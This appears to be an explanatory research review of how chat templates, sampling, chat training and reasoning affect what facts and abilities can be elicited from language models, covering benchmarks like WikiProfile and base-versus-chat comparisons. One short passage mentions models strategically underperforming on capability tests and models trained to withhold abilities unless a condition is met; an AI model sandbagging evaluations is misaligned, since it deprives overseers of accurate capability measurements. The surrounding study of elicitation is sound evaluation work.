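# Whether chat interfaces limit access to latent knowledge in language models

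## What a chat interface does and what latent knowledge means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Most people use these models through a chat interface such as ChatGPT or Claude, where they type a question, get a single reply, and type again. Software combines the exchange into one document, the model continues the document, and the software shows the user part of the continuation.

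A chat window is one of several ways to use a language model. When a model gives a wrong answer in chat, it may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it but failed to produce it because of the question's wording, the formatting or chance variation between replies. Researchers use "latent knowledge" for information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its ordinary answers, and "elicitation" for any procedure meant to bring out what a model knows or can do. How much latent knowledge a chat fails to reveal matters to ordinary users, and it matters more to the companies and public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities and act on the scores.

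### The path of a single question

OpenAI's (2025) documentation for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, follows the question "What is 2 + 2?" through the whole process.

The software places a system message before the user's question. This message gives the model's name, the cutoff date of its training data, the current date and a setting for how much the model should reason (low, medium or high). A message from the application's developer can come next, containing what most people call the system prompt, such as an instruction to use a friendly tone. Users normally see neither message.

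A chat template then turns all this into one string. Each message starts with a special token (a reserved entry in the model's vocabulary), followed by the speaker's role, a marker for where the content begins, the content itself, and another special token that ends the message. After the user's question, the template opens an assistant message and leaves it empty, so the model only has to continue the string from there.

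The model processes the string as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write the probability of a complete answer *a*, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, to a question *q* as a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The user sees none of these numbers. A sampler picks one token and appends it to the string, the model computes the next set of probabilities, and this repeats until the sampler picks a stop token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the sampler draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different replies. Choosing token by token can miss the answer with the highest overall probability. Suppose the first token is A with probability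 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely way to finish has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.18, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.36. Gekhman and colleagues give this as one reason not to infer what a model knows from one generated answer. Another is that the output varies with the phrasing of the question.

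Before gpt-oss answers, it writes a short note that the question is simple arithmetic, in a channel that OpenAI calls "analysis". It then writes "2 + 2 = 4." in a "final" message. Text that a model writes before its final answer is called thinking. OpenAI advises developers not to show this text to users, because the model was not trained to meet the same safety standards in its thinking as in its answer.

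A developer may also need the answer in a fixed format, such as a shopping list that another program can read. OpenAI notes that describing the format in the developer message influences the output but doesn't guarantee it. To guarantee the format, the developer has to use constrained decoding, which blocks, at each sampling step, every token that would break the format.

The software strips the markers and displays the final message. If the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the template combines the old question, the old answer and the new question into a new string. OpenAI recommends dropping the earlier thinking, unless the model called an outside tool during it. When the thinking is dropped, anything the model worked out but left out of its reply is missing from the next turn.

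A language model can also complete plain text, with no roles or markers. Given the string "2 + 2 =", its answer can be read from the probabilities it assigns to what comes next. Factual knowledge can be tested the same way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A tester can give the model a passage about Oasis that stops just before the club's name. A tester can also ask where Oasis first played, or which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Although the fact is the same in each case, a model may name the club when given the band but fail to name the band when given the club.

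### Base models and chat models

Every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training, according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*. Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes this as adjusting the model's parameters Θ to raise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), so that the model gets better at predicting each token from the *k* tokens before it. This produces a base model. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on judgements of which replies people prefer, which produces a chat model, often called "instruction-tuned" in papers. Chat models from the same base can expect different templates, which mark who is speaking. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, were both trained from Mistral-7B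 but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make such models drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's message is missing, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The distinction between base and chat models has also become less clear. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the pretraining data of the language model PLaMo 2 already contained question-and-answer text with the separator token that its chat template uses, so its base model had some chat ability before chat training.

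### Three meanings of latent knowledge

Writers on the subject use "latent" or "hidden" knowledge for different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The Oasis case is an example of an unrecalled fact. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding (the model stores the fact) from recall (the model produces it when asked). They test both using only what the model writes, so an outsider can apply the distinction to a commercial model whose weights are secret. An ordinary user who happens to ask the right question can get the model to produce such a fact.

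Other researchers look for information that is readable inside the model but absent from its text. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier, known as a probe, can learn to read a property such as "this answer is correct" from them. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a score computed from these internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any score that uses only the model's output probabilities. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in the open model Qwen3.5-9B. On logic problems with short chains of inference, a linear probe could still recover the answer even though the model's outputs leaned towards a default. On equivalent problems with longer chains, the signal was weaker at the layer and position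 measured.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model can use it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink in the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets. On Yetman's account, information in a model's activations counts as a representation if the system can exploit it and doing so supports robust behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how to check this using a standard psychological test, in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away and the model must say where he will look. A probe may find information about Maxi's belief in the activations, but it is stronger evidence that the model uses this information if changing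 the activations to encode the other cupboard also changes its answer.

A third body of work studies abilities that a model has but withholds, usually because researchers trained it to give weak answers unless some condition is met. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) adds that models can strategically underperform on the tests meant to measure them.

The question of whether a chat interface limits access to knowledge mainly concerns unrecalled facts and internally readable information. Withheld abilities are useful chiefly as test cases, because experimenters who hid an ability know it exists. The border between the first two categories is uncertain. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may be stored facts that the right prompt would bring out.

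### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models. Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. Babies still drop their toys without concern, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands.

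Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone argues that this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

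In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction so that it does not depend on whether a machine can "know" anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They warn against "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing competence, and describe several ways it can be wrong.

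A test may require a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. For example, answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and this often produced better results. A test may also allow too little computation. One experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering had to fill a gap in a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for their jars. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars" for the thing that was too big, and after more it favoured "glow sticks". One process inside a network may also interfere with another. Small networks that had learned a general method for modular addition still made errors while memorised examples competed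 with it.

This argument can excuse too much, since a defender can find an obstacle behind almost any failure. For example, Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did poorly without a programming tool. Their reply works only if counting isn't part of the ability to reason by analogy, and test scores can't settle whether it is. Millière and Rathkopf therefore treat both failure and success as provisional evidence, which later findings may overturn. The testing guidance from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, makes a more practical distinction between "spurious" bottlenecks, which testers can easily fix, and "real" ones,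 for which they see no obvious fix.

### What counts as an interface effect

The question about chat interfaces is narrower than the question of what competence is. With the model's weights held fixed, how much does performance change when only the interface changes? Let A(m, t, i) be the accuracy of model *m* on task *t* through interface *i*, where *i* covers everything between the task and the score: the wording, the system prompt, the template, the sampling settings, the room for thinking, the output format, the number of turns and the way the tester reads the result. The interface effect of moving from *i* to *j* is

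A(m, t, j) − A(m, t, i)

Testers can vary many of these parts one at a time. *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness, documents separate settings for the question layout, the template and the system prompt that all apply to the same model.

A comparison between a base model and its chat version falls outside the strict definition because chat training changes the weights. It is still relevant because people who use a chat interface are usually using a chat-trained model. Fine-tuning a model to reveal an ability also changes the weights, and it can be unclear whether the training uncovered the ability or created it. If a model still fails under every reasonable way of prompting it, reading its internal states or lightly training it, the failure is a capability limit.

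On these definitions, a score from one interface is a lower bound on what a model can do. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, a model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, though it is less clear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. A low score does not set an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that companies publish their capability results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions, because an outsider with better prompts, better supporting software or more computing power may get more out of the same model.

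Published research often omits those conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They argue that a claim about a model's abilities describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the researchers elicited those abilities. Among articles on models that can reason before they answer, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

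## Facts that are stored but not recalled when a question is asked

Single-fact questions are a good place to look for an interface effect because the answers are short and the model has nothing to work out. But an ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate the two and concluded that the best models store nearly all of its facts but often fail to recall them. Their evidence for storage is fairly strong, but the size of the recall problem is less certain because part of it comes from how the benchmark counts.

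### How WikiProfile tests storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data. They sampled 10,000 pages and used Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro to pick out facts, write questions and discard questions for which a web search found several answers. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten tasks.

Each fact links a subject to an object that appears later in the Wikipedia text. For example, according to the page on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject and Paterson is the object. A direct question would be who the band's bassist was, and a reverse question would be which band Paterson formed with the three former members of Friends Again.

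Two tasks test whether a model stores the fact, and both show it the Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name. In one, the model finishes the sentence. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more tasks test recall without the passage, using two direct and two reverse questions. One question in each pair is close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other is conversational. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions, with four options each.

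The researchers collected eight responses per question from each of 13 models, more than four million in all, and used another language model to grade them. If a question *q* has c correct and i incorrect responses, its grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Partly correct and off-topic responses drop out of the calculation. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four vague ones therefore give a grade of 0.75. The two definitions are:

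- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the passage.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 on all four questions that leave the passage out.

Calderon and colleagues deliberately defined knowing a fact more strictly than encoding it. They argue that one successful reproduction is enough to show that a model stores a fact, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. They tested encoding only with thinking off, so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had not stored, and tested knowledge with thinking both off and on. They count a fact as a recall failure if the model encodes it but does not know it, even with thinking.

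### What the models stored and recalled

The table gives results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all gradable facts. The last column includes facts that a model knew only with thinking off, so it slightly overstates performance with thinking on.

| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
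| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma3-27b | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma3-1b | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively. With thinking, that fell to 11–12%.

Larger models store more facts but do not recall all of them. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, since the larger model had many more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

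Rare facts showed the same pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of about 21 points. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to models' limited storage capacity. Calderon and colleagues conclude that in the best models the difficulty is now in recalling rare facts rather than storing them.

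### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two items, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. This scoring would produce a gap even if the model did equally well with and without the passage. If it passed every item with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. These figures are close to the actual scores of GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro.

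When GPT-5 failed to recall a fact it had encoded, in most cases it could still recall the fact reliably when asked in the other direction. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Out of every 100 encoded facts, it therefore failed on roughly 18 only when asked a reverse question, 9 only when asked a direct question, and 8 in both directions.

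The same results put bounds on how often a single question fails. If GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts, it passes each one at least that often. Its average pass rate on the two is at most 91.5%, which it would reach only if no fact failed both phrasings. A single direct question therefore fails, on average, for between 9% and 17% of encoded facts, and a single reverse question for between 13% and 26%. The headline figure of about a third is the chance that at least one of four questions fails, so a user who asks only once is less likely to see a failure.

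The encoding score needs a similar correction. An encoding rate of 95% could come from two tasks with pass rates of only 78% each if their failures were unrelated, or 95% each if they failed on the same facts. GPT-5 passes a single direct question for at least 79% of all facts, so in a comparison of one task with one direct question, the advantage of having the passage could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

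Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depend on the 0.5 threshold. Even at 0.99, which requires every gradable response to be right, the best models encoded nearly all the facts. This makes it unlikely that lucky samples explain the high encoding rates, but the difference between passing one of two tasks and passing all four questions remains.

The scoring rule also weakens the argument about rare facts. If Gemini-3-Pro passed each item independently, with a probability of 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, it would know about 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, as it did in the test. Yet the encoding rates would differ by only one point. A moderate weakness on rare facts can look like a small storage problem and a large recall problem. The model clearly does worse on rare facts, but comparing a 5-point gap with a 21-point gap does not show that recall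 is the reason.

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides are safer. Direct and reverse questions come in equal numbers and concern the same facts, so the counting does not explain GPT-5's 9-point difference between them. The counting does not explain the improvement with thinking either, because the four questions and the weights stay the same, but the four-question rule does magnify that improvement. If the questions were independent, GPT-5's rise from 62% to 84% would correspond to a rise from about 89% to 96% per question.

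Phrasing made no detectable difference. The researchers compared success rates for the Wikipedia-style and conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models, with thinking on and off, and both open and multiple-choice questions. No difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. This counts against the idea that users lose much by asking in everyday language. But overall rates may be similar even if a model answers correctly about some facts only with the Wikipedia-style wording and about others only with the conversational wording. The result also covers just two careful phrasings, both of which specify the kind of answer required.

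### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The encoding test could also count a correct guess as a stored fact, because a passage about Love and Money might help a model guess the missing name without recalling it.

Calderon and colleagues anticipated this by requiring that the answer not appear in the passage and instructing Gemini-2.5-Pro to reject facts that a reader could infer. They give the example of the airline Airlink, "based in Johannesburg", where "South Africa" would be too easy a completion. Only about 36% of the candidate facts passed three rounds of such checks. One of the examples they accept is less clear-cut. The passage describes a stadium in Athens that fell into disuse and later reopened to host the opening and closing ceremonies of an event, and the answer is the first modern Olympics. They acknowledge that the location is a hint but consider the fact hard enough.

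The small model Gemma3-1b passed an encoding task for only 14% of facts, so for most passages, being able to read English is not enough to guess the answer. But a larger model can draw on much more background knowledge when it guesses, and may do so without writing out any reasoning. A good control would use passages about events after a model's training data ended. The model could not have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure only guessing.

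The names, dates and events surrounding a fact in a passage may also help a model recall the fact from storage, even when they don't make it possible to guess. The test then does show storage, but under unusually favourable conditions. Some facts may also be available only as the next words of a familiar text. Calderon and colleagues accept this, since they define encoding in terms of memorisation and treat wider use of the fact as a separate matter.

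### Questions that run against the order of learning

The weaker results on reverse questions are part of a wider problem called the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to left-to-right training. For example, the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" from text that contains "Oasis", but doesn't directly train it to predict "Oasis" from "Boardwalk".

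*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the reverse fact is absent. The model's weight matrix has separate blocks for the two directions, A to B and B to A. Training on forward statements fills the forward block and leaves the reverse block at zero. Given B, the model then scores the correct A no higher than a wrong answer, and rewording the question could not recover the missing association.

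Calderon and colleagues reach a different conclusion for real facts. When models had to produce the answer, all but one of the 13 did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. In the multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers infer that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it, and in their August 2026 summary they call the reversal curse "a recall problem".

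The multiple-choice result doesn't establish that much. If the question is who first played at the Boardwalk and one of the options is Oasis, the band's name is already in the prompt. The model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could therefore pick the right option without being able to go from the club to the band.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that they store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. Across four benchmarks, models improved on reverse questions only if training had made them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Measurements of the models' internal states were consistent with two separate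 entries and showed little sign of a shared one, so a model that answers in both directions may have learned the fact twice.

This may also explain why the difference is much smaller on WikiProfile than the simplified model would suggest. Many sentences on the web mention Oasis and the Boardwalk, and some name the club first, so a model can learn both directions for many real facts. For other facts, it may have learned only one direction. A model can therefore fail a reverse question because it never learned the association in that direction, even if it answers the direct question correctly.

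### Recognising an answer and producing it

Language models often learn to recognize whether a proposed answer is right before they can recall the right answer themselves. To track this, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained models of two sizes from each of four open families on these sentences. After each round of training, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right.

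Every model learned to judge answers before it could produce them. For a time, a model could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure while almost never naming it. With enough training the gap usually closed, though it persisted in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off. These experiments are good evidence that a model can store a fact too weakly to recall it in response to an open question.

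The researchers found similar gaps in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they tested the models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. At these rates, if the model judged a correct and an incorrect score separately, it would accept only the correct one in 70% of cases and only the incorrect one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases it would accept both or reject both.

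These percentages are not directly comparable, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on an exact basketball score. A model that recognises an answer has probably learned something relevant, but it may not have stored the exact fact. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song had held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. The models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with an updated one in training, several models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and the new answer as correct.

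### Why thinking helps with single-step facts

Thinking helps models recall facts, such as where a band played, even though recall does not involve the successive steps that make thinking useful in mathematics. On WikiProfile, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without thinking, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most on the kinds of questions that models had answered least well without it. It added 19 points to GPT-5's results on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

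Calderon and colleagues take the difference between encoded and unencoded facts as a sign that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. This is plausible, but the four-question rule may explain some of the difference. A model is more likely to have missed only one of the four questions when the fact is encoded, so a small improvement is enough to make that fact count as known, while an unencoded fact usually needs a larger one.

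Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause more directly in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested three models whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". They drew 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

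Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more as *k* grew, and in one case almost doubled it. Thinking apparently brings out some answers that a model almost never gives without it. If it only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as *k* grows, since repeated sampling would find those answers anyway. To check whether the models were breaking questions into steps, Gekhman and colleagues compared simple questions with those labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. The complex questions showed no clear extra benefit, but fewer than 100 of the 1,000 questions were multi-step, too few to rule out a difference.

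The researchers identified two mechanisms, using Gemini-2.5-Flash for the detailed tests.

**Extra computation.** A model processes every token through its layers, so a longer text before the answer gives it more computation to find the fact. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, the accuracy of single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real thinking reached about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so filler produced most of the gain for single answers. The gap between filler and real thinking was wider when the researchers allowed many samples.

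Switching thinking on might itself help, for instance because training included more examples in that mode, so the researchers also tried using the filler sentence just once. Repeating it worked better, which shows that the length of the filler matters. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

When a model thinks before answering a factual question, it often lists facts on the same topic. Gemini-2.5-Flash named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without thinking, but when it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether such lists help. They extracted the facts from the thinking text, removed any that restated the question or linked the answer to it, and gave the rest to the model in the prompt with thinking switched off. The earlier kings were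 enough for the model to name Birendra, whereas with filler text of the same length it named the seventh king.

The result held across both question sets. The extracted facts clearly outperformed filler of equal length and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from thinking. When the researchers kept thinking switched on but replaced the thinking text with the facts, the model matched its full performance on EntityQuestions using much less compute. The lists may still have contained the answer, because the filter removed it only where a statement connected it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

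Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each statement in the thinking text. When all the statements were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 71.1% on EntityQuestions. When at least one was false, the figures were 26.4% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, and those that followed a false statement were still less likely to be right. Keeping only the attempts that contained facts, all of them correct, would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3%, but would require an outside check of every statement.

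Prompting a model to think does not always bring these benefits. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of the eight responses. Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step more often produced at least one correct answer, but less often produced it reliably. An extra instruction can help slightly even in models trained to think. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four such models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, recall scores rose by 1.1% on one question set and 1.3% on another. The same words did not help with mathematics, perhaps because the models had already learned to reason well about it.

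Models do not always recall more facts when they think longer. Davidson and colleagues found that higher reasoning-effort settings made little difference to whether GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models could produce prices, scores and lottery numbers. This may reflect the limit seen in the filler experiment, where additional length stopped helping. Recalling related facts may also help less with isolated numbers, since knowing who won a lottery does not help a model work out which numbers came up.

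### What a question on its own leaves out

WikiProfile does not test whether completing a text is a better way to get facts out of a model than asking a question. One of its two encoding tasks is a question, and a model that answers it correctly counts as encoding the fact. Calderon and colleagues included it because chat models are trained to answer questions and may continue an unfinished sentence sensibly without stating the fact. WikiProfile compares tasks that follow a relevant passage with a question that stands alone. Separate pass rates for the completion and the question after the passage would show whether the question format makes models less likely to produce the fact.

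A bare question mainly lacks surrounding information. Gekhman and colleagues improved recall by adding related facts to an ordinary prompt, with thinking off and the weights unchanged. A user could do the same in a chat window, but would need to know those facts already. Someone who asks which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club can't add facts about Oasis, because they don't know that Oasis is the answer. Thinking partly solves this problem by having the model generate the related facts itself.

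A user who has a possible answer in mind can also ask the model to check it, and can turn a reverse question into a direct one by naming the candidate and asking where it first played. Models tend to answer direct questions better. This does not help a user with no candidates, and a model may confirm an outdated or nearly correct answer. When a model fails to recall a fact even with thinking, WikiProfile cannot show whether the question was poor or the model learned the association in only one direction.

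## How chat training and the chat template change accuracy

Researchers who compare a chat model in its template with a base model given plain text are measuring the combined effect of chat training and the template. Anyone who runs an open model can leave out the template, but changing the prompt does not restore the weights the model had before chat training.

### Why one of the four comparisons is missing

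The obvious experiment would test the base model and the chat model, each with plain text and with the template. The base model with the template is the one difficult combination, because the model may never have seen the special tokens that mark the turns. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a similar case, a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that learned to follow instructions in a plain-text layout. The model's vocabulary lacks the usual chat tokens, and it treats them as noise, though the test covered only four questions. A base model that scores badly inside a template may likewise be unable to read the markers. Other base models could score better just because they saw template tokens in pretraining, as PLaMo 2 did with its template's separator token.

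With the other three scores, researchers can still split the total difference into two steps:

A(chat, template) − A(base, plain) = [A(chat, plain) − A(base, plain)] + [A(chat, template) − A(chat, plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of chat training when both models get plain text. The second is the effect of the interface, since the weights stay the same. The missing score would show whether the template's effect on the chat model comes from its training or whether the same text would affect any model that way.

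*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) used this three-way design to study how eight pairs of models talk about themselves. The base models used language such as "I feel" in 5.5% of replies. The chat models used it in 15% of replies to plain text and 1% of replies to templated prompts. Comparing only the base models with the templated chat models would show a drop of 4.5 points, but not that the rate rose by 9.5 points with chat training and fell by 14 with the template. These figures describe style, but gains and losses in accuracy can offset each other in the same way.

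Some researchers avoid the problem by giving both models plain text. *LLM DNA* (2025) argues that this is fairer, but its evidence concerns how well a method identifies related models, not how well the models answer questions. Plain text also disadvantages the chat model, which was trained to answer inside the template.

### Base models ahead on school arithmetic

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report the most striking result in favour of base models. They tested eight pairs of open models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), Math-500 (harder mathematics), a set of altered Math-500 problems, and MedCalc (clinical calculations). They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right (pass@20).

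On GSM8K, seven of the eight base models beat their chat versions when the prompt contained no worked examples. With eight examples, only four did, and the other four chat versions scored higher. The table gives pass@20 percentages for five pairs.

| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
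| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The largest gap was 32.7 points, for Llama3-70B. On average across all eight pairs, the base models led by about 20 points without examples, while the chat models led by half a point with examples.

Chat training is unlikely to have removed the ability to do this arithmetic. The chat version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 17 points below the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B without examples and 10 points above it with them. Kimi-K2's weights were the same both times, so the 28-point gain in its own score is an interface effect. Munjal and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models depend more on examples to bring out their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the examples showed the models how to format answers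 so the grader could read them.

Munjal and colleagues also sampled the base and chat models differently. For the base models, they used a branching method that takes the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each one greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. They sampled the chat models 20 times at a temperature of 0.05, which produces much less variety. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. At 0.05 the power is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sampler picks the second about once in 3,300 draws. Most of a chat model's 20 attempts were therefore probably close copies, and pass@20 favors attempts that differ.

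The researchers also collected answers from the base and chat models differently. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then extracted the first final answer from their text. The chat models had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured format, and a program repaired malformed responses. Munjal and colleagues say they wanted to test whether chat models still win when base models get a stronger sampling method. Their experiment answers that question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chat training, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling for future work.

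### What the other benchmarks add

The base models' lead on MedCalc is harder to explain by a lack of examples, because six of the eight led without an example and seven led with one. But most of the lead came from certain kinds of question. With one example, the base models led by an average of 21 points on risk scores, 20 on severity scores and 25 on diagnosis across the eight pairs. The two sides were within 3 points on laboratory, physical and dosage calculations, and the chat models led by 11 on dates. Many clinical risk and severity scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can include the right one by chance. This would favour the branching method even if the base models knew no more medicine than the chat models.

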